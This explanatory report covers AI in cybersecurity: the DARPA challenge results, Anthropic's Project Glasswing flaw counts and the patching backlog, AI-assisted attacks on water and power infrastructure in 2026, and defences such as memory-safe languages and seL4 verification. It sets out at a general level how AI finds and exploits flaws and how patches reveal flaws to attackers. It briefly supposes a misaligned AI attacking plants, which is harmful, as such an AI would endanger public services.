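DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a two-year contest to see how much of the work of finding and repairing flaws machines could do alone. In the final, in August 2025, systems built by seven teams spent about 143 hours on real open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most modelled on old ones. A system could earn up to six points for a patch but only two for an input that triggered the flaw, and late answers earned less.

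DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA at first put the number of planted flaws at 70, which gave rates of 77% and 61%. In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

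Anyone running only one of these systems should expect to find fewer flaws, since the totals count a flaw if any of the seven found it. The flaws were also fairly easy to find. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reran the challenges and showed that ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, could find 34 of the 63. Language models helped most when a program's inputs had to follow complicated rules, or when the system had information about which lines of code had just changed. Reliability mattered as much as skill. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably caused two of the leading systems to fail.

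The AI systems had more trouble repairing flaws than finding them. Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI repair tools, and had experts read the patches that passed every automatic test. The experts judged 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some patches stopped a crash but left its cause in place, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Another removed the flaw but gave images the wrong colours at their edges. Even the two highest-scoring finalists got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. These error rates explain why maintainers want to read a patch before they release it, though all of these tools used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably do better.

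The finalists also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 12 of them.

*Cybersecurity AI* tested AI agents defending machines under active attack, whereas nobody was attacking the programs during DARPA's final. In each of 23 matches, two teams of agents received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other team's. Both teams used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Defenders patched at least one flaw 54.3% of the time, while attackers got in 28.3% of the time.

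Many of the patched machines had lost some service, so this is a less clear win for defence than it looks. Defenders patched the machine and kept everything running in only 23.9% of cases, and in only 15.2% did they also keep the intruder out. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, but with 46 results on each side, a real gap of ten or fifteen points could easily go undetected. Defenders also started with the administrator's password, while attackers had only the machine's address.

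### Project Glasswing

The largest trial so far began on 7 April, when Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing. Its partners at launch were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. These partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software received the AI model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work only. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

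Anthropic's reason was that the model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have similar models. It wanted the makers of the most widely used software to search their own code first.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version. The partners have published few details, because the usual practice is to keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days while the software's maintainers write a patch.

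The public record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. By May the model had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious, in more than 1,000 projects. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had carefully checked 1,752 of them. They found that 1,587 (about nine in ten) were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. It had therefore rated about three in ten of the real flaws too high.

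Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws of all severities by 2 November, according to the company's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic says this human review is the bottleneck. The 94% is a little high because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

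Of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had made by November, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Skipping this check gets reports out faster, but it leaves the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, to work out which flaws are real.

Repair has gone much more slowly than discovery. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves the earlier counts from May.

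| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number of known, unpatched flaws tripled. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data they couldn't see. Anthropic has partly answered the complaint about trust by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that it had the finding when it claimed to.

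In May, Anthropic attributed the slow repairs partly to most reports being less than 90 days old, which was reasonable at the time. By November, all 1,596 of those reports were well past 90 days old, and even if all 629 patches had been for them, maintainers would have fixed fewer than 40%. The true share could be higher if Anthropic missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement, or if many of the early reports were duplicates. Anthropic has since found many duplicates and lowered some of its totals.

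Maintainers seem to lack time more than willingness. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. When Anthropic expanded the project, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches installed.

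### What the new model added

Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a program that transfers data between computers. The model's four other reports were false alarms, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post by curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg. Curl is among the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, and Stenberg saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than the AI tools that had already searched the code.

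Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June. It combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the plausible range is wide, from 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure whether a model can exploit a flaw, so they show a clear jump in that skill.

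Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so AISLE's result doesn't settle whether small models could find these flaws themselves. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's clearest advantages for defenders are fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter, both of which save scarce human time.

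SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that after Mythos Preview found a single flaw in Curl, people in a community effort found 18 more, including one that was 25 years old. A later release fixed all 18. This is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes that good tools will soon exhaust the flaws in a mature program, although only four of the 18 were of medium severity and the rest were low.

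### A comparison with firms that had no access

Anthropic's counts can't show how many flaws its partners would have found without the model. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tried to estimate this by comparing 13 firms that had early access to it with 267 Chinese firms. The 13 are the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The Chinese firms make a useful comparison because Anthropic's terms had barred them from all of its models since September 2025, so none could join later. They had other AI tools, including Chinese models, but these were considerably weaker at hacking.

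Mosk counted the flaws in each firm's products that became public each month from October 2025 to September 2026, and compared how fast the totals grew for the Glasswing firms and the Chinese firms. If the Chinese firms' disclosures had risen by 20% and the Glasswing firms' by 140%, he would have concluded that access had doubled disclosures, since 2.4 is twice 1.2. The result is right only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no significant difference in their growth before the launch, and no effect when he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier.

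Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month on top of an average of 29. Disclosures of flaws that could do a lot of damage rose about two and a half times. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, roughly doubled, so the increase was not limited to mistakes in handling memory, which AI finds easily because they make a program crash.

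Two changes suggest that the firms were not just releasing old flaws they already knew about. The typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32.

"More than doubled" is probably the upper end of Mythos Preview's own effect. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, though Mosk had to end that comparison in May, while the effect was still growing, because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's ordinary public models. Claude Opus 4.6 was already available by February, and when Mosk separated out the period since then, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. On all of these measures, the firms with access disclosed many more flaws.

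Repair did not get slower, at least for the flaws Mosk could follow. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outsiders' findings to software makers, records when it reports each flaw and when the maker releases a patch. Glasswing firms took no longer to fix the reported flaws than before, and Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The groups that package software for Linux users still typically passed on a patch within a day.

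These records leave out flaws that nobody has fixed or announced yet. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Even allowing for flaws that the partners fixed in private systems and didn't need to announce, a large backlog that is missing from these records could be building up.

### Did attackers lose anything?

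Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting when the flaw became public, which Mosk calls zero-day exploitation, fell by about 70%.

These falls in the share of flaws exploited do not necessarily mean fewer attacks, because the share also falls when a group publishes more flaws. If attackers exploit six of a group's flaws each month, the share drops from 1.5% to 0.6% when the group goes from publishing 400 flaws a month to 1,000. Something like this seems to have happened with the Glasswing firms. They published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, and the number of zero-days did not change significantly. Mosk calls the decline in the share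 "suggestive rather than established". The counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but they are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

Attackers apparently ignored the extra flaws, which is still good news because publishing twice as many could have given them twice as many openings. But removing these flaws gained little if attackers would never have found them. This objection, from Eric Rescorla, gets weaker as attackers obtain models like Mythos Preview. A real reduction in zero-days would also take time to appear, because attackers had already developed most of the ones they used in mid-2026 before the launch.

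Other companies may have benefited indirectly. Software makers often pay outside researchers for valid reports of flaws, and these researchers had no access to the model. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. A researcher who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in code from other firms outside China. Researchers were no more likely to stop work altogether. If the shift is real, some human effort moved to code that the model had not yet searched. The shift was small, though. Even researchers who had mostly worked on Glasswing code each reported only about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of the decline may have started before the launch.

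The study's main weakness is that Anthropic did not choose its partners at random. All 13 firms are headquartered in the United States, most are among the world's largest software makers, and they can afford the staff to check what a model finds. Chinese firms are smaller and must follow stricter disclosure rules, which forbid them to share details of flaws with most foreign organisations. Mosk found no sign that these rules tightened around the launch, but he could not see flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

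The study and Anthropic's figures together provide good evidence that a rich software company with early access can find far more serious flaws without slowing its repair of those it chooses to publish. The study provides little evidence about hospitals that only buy software or about volunteer projects, for which the dashboard's 12% is a better guide. Mosk observed when firms released patches, not when customers installed them, so these results don't yet show how much safer the computers in use have become.

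### What a patch tells an attacker

Releasing a patch also helps attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. If the patch adds a check that a user's name is no longer than 64 letters, an attacker knows to send a longer name to any computer that still runs the old version. With open-source software, the change may be visible in the public code before most users have received the update.

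AI makes this comparison easier. In DARPA's final, language models were especially good at working out how to trigger a flaw when they knew which lines had changed. Those changes had introduced flaws, but reading a patch takes much the same skill. ExploitGym, one of the tests in Epoch AI's index, comes close to measuring the next step. The model gets a description of a known flaw and has to write an exploit that runs the attacker's own code. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120. Perhaps a third of these flaws can't be exploited this way, so the success rates among those that can would be higher. However, the test also switches off standard protections that an attacker would normally face.

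In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was giving defenders less time. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep AI hacking abilities from malicious users.

Of the Glasswing firms' flaws that were published between January 2024 and March 2026 and that attackers are known to have used, 57% were already in use on the day of publication. For most other companies, the first evidence of an attack typically came 17 days after publication. These figures are based on when someone noticed an attack, so the attacks may have started earlier. They also predate Glasswing. Mosk could not estimate whether the delay has shortened since, because attackers had begun using only five of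 the Glasswing firms' newly published flaws in the 90 days after publication.

Mosk did find that the number of the firms' flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Security researchers write much of this code as a demonstration, but it also makes attacks easier. Attackers had not taken up the extra code by the time his data ended, perhaps because they already had more flaws than they could exploit. If AI agents remove that limit, the extra disclosures could become more dangerous.

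The rules for announcing flaws may also need to change. Under the convention Anthropic follows, whoever finds a flaw waits about 45 days after a patch comes out before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. That delay protects users only from attackers who can't work out the flaw from the patch, and a capable AI model can increasingly do that for them.

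## Protecting infrastructure that is slow to update

Many of the organisations that are slowest to install patches provide essential services. Hospitals, water works, power companies and town councils often keep equipment for decades. Small computers called industrial controllers run pumps, valves and generators. Many of these controllers have outdated software and weak passwords, according to a security executive in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*. Updates are hard to schedule because hospitals never close and restarting a controller may stop the water supply.

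These organisations also have few people to do the work. John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, told SC Media about a water utility with 900 employees and one IT person, who looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. Engineers who understand both control systems and networks are scarce, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026).

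Slow patching is common well beyond infrastructure. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites British government figures from 2025 showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used a second proof of identity at login, and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

### Why small targets became worth attacking

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, August 2025) argues that this neglect used to be a fairly sensible risk. There were far more vulnerable organisations than people with the skill to attack them. Many of those people could earn a good living legally, and the police sometimes caught the ones who chose crime. Attackers therefore concentrated on victims who were likely to pay, and a small organisation with poor security could expect to be left alone.

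AI changes that calculation by replacing skilled labour. To use invented numbers, suppose an attack on a small town takes $20,000 worth of a criminal's time and has a 10% chance of producing a $50,000 ransom. The expected income is $5,000, which is less than the cost, so criminals don't attempt it. If an AI agent can do the work for $500, the attack pays even with a 2% chance of success. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems concludes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that obscurity no longer protects anyone.

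Murphy and Stone also expect attackers to develop exploits sooner. An organisation that spends three years catching up with today's best defenders may therefore still be too slow. They think many organisations will invest more, but probably only after serious losses.

The argument about profit is limited, because a criminal still has to negotiate a ransom and launder the money, and a town with no money to pay is a poor victim however little the break-in costs. These obstacles don't protect towns from people who want disruption for its own sake, and cheaper attacks let those people hit more towns at once.

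### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a freely available program that uses a language model to automate much of an intrusion. Security testers use such programs with the owner's permission, but attackers had used ARTEX against companies in finance, energy, healthcare and many other sectors. In some cases they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours, according to The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). The FBI also warned that attackers were going through weaker suppliers to reach better-protected customers. After one compromise, which affected users of a cloud backup service, attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts.

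The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed on 30 November. MeriTalk reports that CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving AI agents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators, but did not say how many. On 5 December the FBI warned the public of campaigns, under way since at least October, in which AI tools did much of the work with limited human involvement.

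Attacks on wealthy targets also succeeded. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* describes recent breaches of an unclassified CIA system, systems at the Agriculture Department, and an FBI database that police use for warrants and background checks. According to The New York Times, officials increasingly suspect that hackers affiliated with China used ARTEX in these breaches. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China rejects the accusation.

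Switzerland has published the most specific figures. On 24 November, its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced in *Hot topics* (2026) the country's first confirmed attacks with AI agents and said that every attack it knew of had succeeded. Two days later, it counted five attacks, four of them successful. Three had targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those three had succeeded without causing major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The agency did not explain why the count had changed.

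The four-out-of-five figure is a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed, because organisations are much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, which looks like the automated scanning that every network receives all day. The Swiss agency also found that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October, but nobody knows how many people use them.

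CISA found that attackers are using the same techniques and exploiting the same flaws as before, but that AI agents let them "operate at a greater speed and scale", as MeriTalk quotes the agency. Britain's NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest updates. Since September 2026 it has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it also traces to familiar weaknesses such as missing or factory-default passwords.

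This is fairly good news for defenders, because measures that stopped these techniques before should still stop them. It also suggests that attackers have not yet needed the inventiveness that AISI observed on its hardened range, though they may start to use it once the easy targets are gone.

### What stopped working, and for how long

The attacks that did most to stop machinery hit control systems at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. In the city of Braham, the treatment plant went offline and officials asked residents to use as little water as possible, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). Staff had the plant running again in just under two hours. The cities of Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their services going by switching to manual control, according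 to WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack*.

The wave of attacks reached 12 states. Some places had flooding or low water pressure, and some authorities told residents to boil their water. Around the same time, hackers linked to Iran shut down a British power plant for four days, according to Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*, citing The Telegraph. The plant was so small that a government source called it "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid.

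It is unclear how much AI contributed to the attacks on water systems. On 19 August five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI against a common type of industrial controller. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attackers had used AI to write their code, and that this type of controller had played a key role in the water system attacks.

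A short outage is most dangerous in hospitals. In October an attack forced a small hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, to send critical patients elsewhere and keep its records on paper, though its emergency room stayed open, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). None of the reports of these attacks in 2026 mentions a death, but cyberattacks can kill by delaying care. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, and King's College Hospital later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

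These incidents were far from catastrophic. The water and power outages whose durations are known lasted between two hours and four days, and the places affected could get help from elsewhere.

If many systems failed at once, each outage could last longer, because few people can repair them. According to Help Net Security, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that companies built their response teams to handle one incident and now face attacks on several sites at once. The Legal 500 notes that outside specialists can also be hard to hire during a surge in incidents. If 300 water plants failed on the same day, many could wait far longer for help than Braham did.

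### What each protection does

The agencies recommend much the same measures, and advise using several together because none is enough alone.

| Measure | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer systems exposed to the internet | Strangers find and attack a system directly | An intruder gets in through an employee's computer or a supplier |
| Logins that resist phishing | A thief uses a stolen password | A software flaw lets an intruder skip the login |
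| Separate networks | An intruder moves from office email to the pumps | Staff leave a connection open for convenience |
| Least privilege | One stolen account opens everything | An intruder takes over an administrator's account |
| Manual operation and tested recovery | A break-in becomes a long outage | Staff are too few, or have never practised |

Roth wants the largest reductions in exposure, asking organisations to justify every feature, supplier connection and long-lived password, and to withdraw some online services entirely. Withdrawing services suits organisations with few staff, because they then have fewer services to patch and monitor.

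A login that resists phishing uses a secret stored in a phone or a small hardware key. The device uses the secret only with the genuine website's address, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen login details an average of eight minutes after the first infection, according to MeriTalk. Few organisations could react in that time, so it is better to make stolen passwords useless.

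The evidence for asking for a second proof of identity is unusually strong. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that it cut the risk of an account takeover by about 99% among the company's business customers. Their figure covers every kind of second proof, including weaker ones such as text messages, but it predates intrusions run by AI agents.

The evidence for the other measures comes mostly from individual cases. The best example of manual operation is Minnesota, where several cities lost automated control and still delivered safe water. Two days after those attacks began, CISA and its counterparts in Australia, Britain and Canada published advice on isolating vital equipment so that operators can keep essential services running by hand or through a backup system during a breach.

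Some of these measures take far more time and money than others. An employee can take a forgotten login page off the internet in an afternoon. Separating the networks of an old plant may take new equipment and months of work by one of those scarce engineers. Manual operation requires trained people on every shift, an expense that many owners automated their plants to avoid.

Organisations also need to decide faster. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds, but the decision to shut down an important system takes an hour. CISA recommends choosing in advance who has the authority to disconnect a system under attack, which costs almost nothing. For now, AI agents make this easier because they act quickly rather than stealthily, so a sudden burst of activity often reveals them.

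### The price of haste

Patching quickly is the most familiar advice, and the hardest for these organisations to follow. The Swiss agency tells them to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours, according to Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI*. Meanwhile, large firms are using AI to find flaws, which has led to far more updates. Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) reports that Microsoft's November release addressed 1,235 flaws, up from 63 a year earlier. The British agency's chief technology officer had told organisations to prepare for such a "patch wave", according to The Record.

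In mid-November a series of outages made many people wonder whether hurried patching had itself become dangerous. Microsoft's email and office services failed for more than 24 hours. A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had problems. Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that the Trump administration saw no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

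Officials attributed only one of these outages directly to a security patch. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed a software patch for the failure of the NSA's classified network, which the agency had said happened during routine maintenance. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix, combined with heavy traffic and reduced server capacity. It had begun installing the fix in the summer but did not say what it was for. The Transportation Department traced the FAA's failure to a router installed while a contractor was replacing old cables. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update.

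Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was at times causing "short-term disruption", according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026). Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Senator Mark Warner linked the outages to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. It also reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said she suspected that multiple patches had caused the NSA's outage. Rushed patching is a plausible cause, but the companies' own explanations mostly describe ordinary mistakes.

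An organisation can still be right to install a patch before testing it. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of taking a hospital's records offline for a day, a week of testing would catch the fault, and an attack would take the records offline for two weeks. Counting only days lost, the hospital should install the patch at once if the chance of an attack during the week of testing is more than about 1 in 700.

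A faulty patch is more dangerous when thousands of hospitals install it on the same morning, because they can't then take each other's patients. A supplier can reduce this danger by sending an update to a few sites first and to the rest a day later. Hospitals can also wait to fix most flaws. Of about 100,000 flaws that became public in 2026, the research firm VulnCheck knew of attacks using 1,363, or 1.4%. That share could rise as more attackers use AI agents. Hospitals can wait longest to update equipment that outsiders can't reach, so separating networks also gives staff time to test patches.

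### Who should pay

A water company, like a software maker, bears only part of the harm when its security fails. Murphy and Stone point out that companies are rarely liable for the harm a breach does to other people. Governments can correct this with rules or money.

The United States has struggled both to require better security and to fund it. Sabin reports that under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic security measures at water utilities but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. Federal cuts and uncertainty about grants have since left local governments with less help. A rule without funding would do little for a utility whose only IT person is already overworked.

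Watters wants the government to fund small utilities directly, with shared tools for detecting attacks and regional teams, so that each town doesn't have to build its own security programme. Watters runs a security company and might profit from this, but the arithmetic supports the idea. One security engineer at $120,000 a year would cost a town of 2,000 people $60 each. If 30 such towns shared three engineers, the cost would be $6 each. (These figures are also invented.)

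National taxpayers should probably pay for most of such a team, because some of the attackers work for foreign governments and towns are not expected to pay for their own defence against foreign armies. Local customers could reasonably pay for routine upkeep, such as replacing a worn-out controller with one that accepts updates.

Britain is planning a national system of AI agents to spot threats to critical infrastructure and expects it to be working within five years, according to LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days*. Attackers are moving faster, and the number of tools freely available to them nearly doubled in about two months. The Cloud Security Alliance wants organisations to be able to buy and adopt a new defence within two to four weeks, which few public purchasing departments can do.

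### Stopped or slowed

CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, wrote in the agency's October strategy that there is "no guarantee that a strong defense will eliminate intrusions", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy*. A state or a misaligned AI that wants to disable a particular plant can keep trying, so better security would probably only slow it down.

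Disabling one plant is not enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a region has 100 power and water plants and can cope unless at least 50 fail together. An attacker with an 80% chance of disabling each plant would expect to disable 80. If hardening cuts that chance to 30%, the expected number falls to 30, and the chance of reaching 50 falls below 1 in 10,000. Imperfect security at each plant could therefore protect the region very well.

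As with layered barriers, a shared flaw would undo this protection, and the summer's attacks concentrated on a few common types of equipment. Some plants are also more important than others, so an attacker might need to attack only the five largest. Governments that can't afford to protect everything should probably start with those plants and with equipment that would take months to replace.

Manual operation is the best safeguard against a very capable attacker, because even a highly skilled hacker cannot take control of a valve that only a person can turn, but people may not be able to keep it up for long. In a Black Book Research survey of 284 people who buy security for European hospitals, 59% were confident that their hospital could operate safely for 24 hours without its main electronic records, but only 14% were confident about 72 hours (ITPro, *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly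 hitting patient care*, 2026). Only a quarter reported a full rehearsal in the past year. By these buyers' estimates, most of their hospitals could not keep operating safely if an attacker took records offline for a week.

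## Building software without whole classes of flaws

Patches, separate networks and manual controls are ways to cope with software that will continue to have flaws. Developers can also write programs in which certain kinds of flaw cannot occur. They can switch programming languages, confine each part of a program so that its failures stay local, or prove mathematically that the code does what it should. For decades, such proofs were too expensive for nearly all software. AI is now making them much cheaper, but the mathematical skill it uses to do so also threatens the encryption that secure software relies on.

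### Memory-safe languages

In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, the programmer has to keep track of how long each piece of data in memory is and when the program has finished with it. The Heartbleed flaw came from a mistake about length. A visitor could send a server a short message, claim that it was 64,000 characters long and ask for it back. The server returned the message along with whatever lay after it in memory, which could include passwords. Another common mistake is to keep using a piece of memory after the program has released it, when an attacker may have put something else there. Microsoft traced about 70% of its security flaws to mistakes with memory, and Google found the same share among serious flaws in its Chrome browser.

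Memory-safe languages rule out these mistakes. In Rust, the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) tracks which part of the program owns each piece of data and rejects code that might use the data after it has been released. The finished program stops if it tries to read past the end of a list. Java is also memory-safe, but it has to find and free unused memory while the program runs, which makes it awkward for operating systems.

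The best evidence comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Google left most of the old C and C++ in place and wrote a growing share of new code in safe languages. Memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and below 20% in 2025. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the decline in share wasn't just the result of other flaws increasing. By November 2025 Android contained about five million lines of Rust, one of those languages, and Google had found one potential memory flaw in them, before release. Android's C and C++ had historically produced about 1,000 per million lines. People have had longer to search the older code, so the comparison overstates Rust's advantage, but hardly by a factor of a thousand. Google also found that Rust changes took about 25% less time to review and that it had to withdraw large ones only a quarter as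 often, so the safer language doesn't seem to have slowed its programmers.

Google could leave old code alone because people gradually find and fix its flaws, so the oldest code tends to have the fewest left. But the evidence for this depends on how hard people searched. AI tools now find decades-old flaws, as they did in curl, which strengthens the case for rewriting old code too. In June 2025 the NSA and CISA published guidance on the importance of memory-safe languages.

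Programs written in a safe language can still have many flaws. The log4j flaw was in a Java program that carried out instructions hidden in the text it was recording. Rust programmers can also switch off some of the checks in sections marked "unsafe", which is sometimes necessary to control hardware. Even when a program stops instead of misbehaving, the stop can cause an outage. In November 2025 an oversized configuration file made a Rust program at Cloudflare halt, and many websites were unavailable for hours.

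### Isolation

Isolation applies least privilege inside a computer. Chrome, for example, processes web pages in separate compartments that can't open the user's files. An attacker who takes over one needs a second flaw to get out. Chrome's developers follow a "rule of two", under which a piece of code may do at most two of three things: handle data from strangers, use an unsafe language, or run without isolation.

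DARPA tested the idea on an unmanned Boeing helicopter in HACMS, a research programme that began in 2012. Engineers put the camera software in its own compartment, and professional hackers started with full control of that compartment. The hackers could crash the compartment, but they couldn't break out of it or disturb the flight.

Compartments usually have to exchange some data, and an attacker can abuse the connections they use to do so. Programs on the same chip can also leak information through timing. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, let one program infer another's secrets by measuring how quickly the processor responded. Above all, a flaw in the software that enforces isolation can break it.

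### Proving a program correct

On the helicopter, that software was seL4, a kernel developed by a research group in Sydney. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program is allowed to do, so a single flaw in it can break all the isolation between those programs.

Formal verification covers every situation a kernel could face, including those that nobody thinks to test. People write a specification, which is a mathematical description of what the program may do, and then a proof that every possible run of the code stays within it. A computer checks each step of the proof. Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced such a proof for the seL4 kernel in 2009. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Testing had found 16 mistakes in the code, and the verification found 144 more. Later proofs showed that seL4 stops programs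 from reading or changing each other's data without permission, and that the machine code matches the C, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

As long as its assumptions hold, a proof like this rules out the flaws it covers, however skilled the attacker. That makes it unusually valuable against a misaligned AI that hacks better than any person.

The proof makes the fairly demanding assumptions that the hardware works as its manual describes, that a small amount of start-up and low-level code is correct, and that any device that can write directly to memory is trustworthy or under control. It does not rule out leaks through timing.

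The work was also very expensive. Writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20, including the tools the team had to build. The team thought it could build and verify a similar kernel in about eight person-years, and later put the cost at roughly $400 a line. Verifying one new feature that affected many parts of the kernel took about one more person-year. At 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying the more than 20 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 46,000 person-years, even if larger programs were no harder to verify per line.

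### What a proof leaves out

Suppose software must sort a list of patients by age, and its specification requires only that the output be in order of age. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. The specification should also have required that every patient in the input appear in the output, and omissions like this are harder to see in real specifications.

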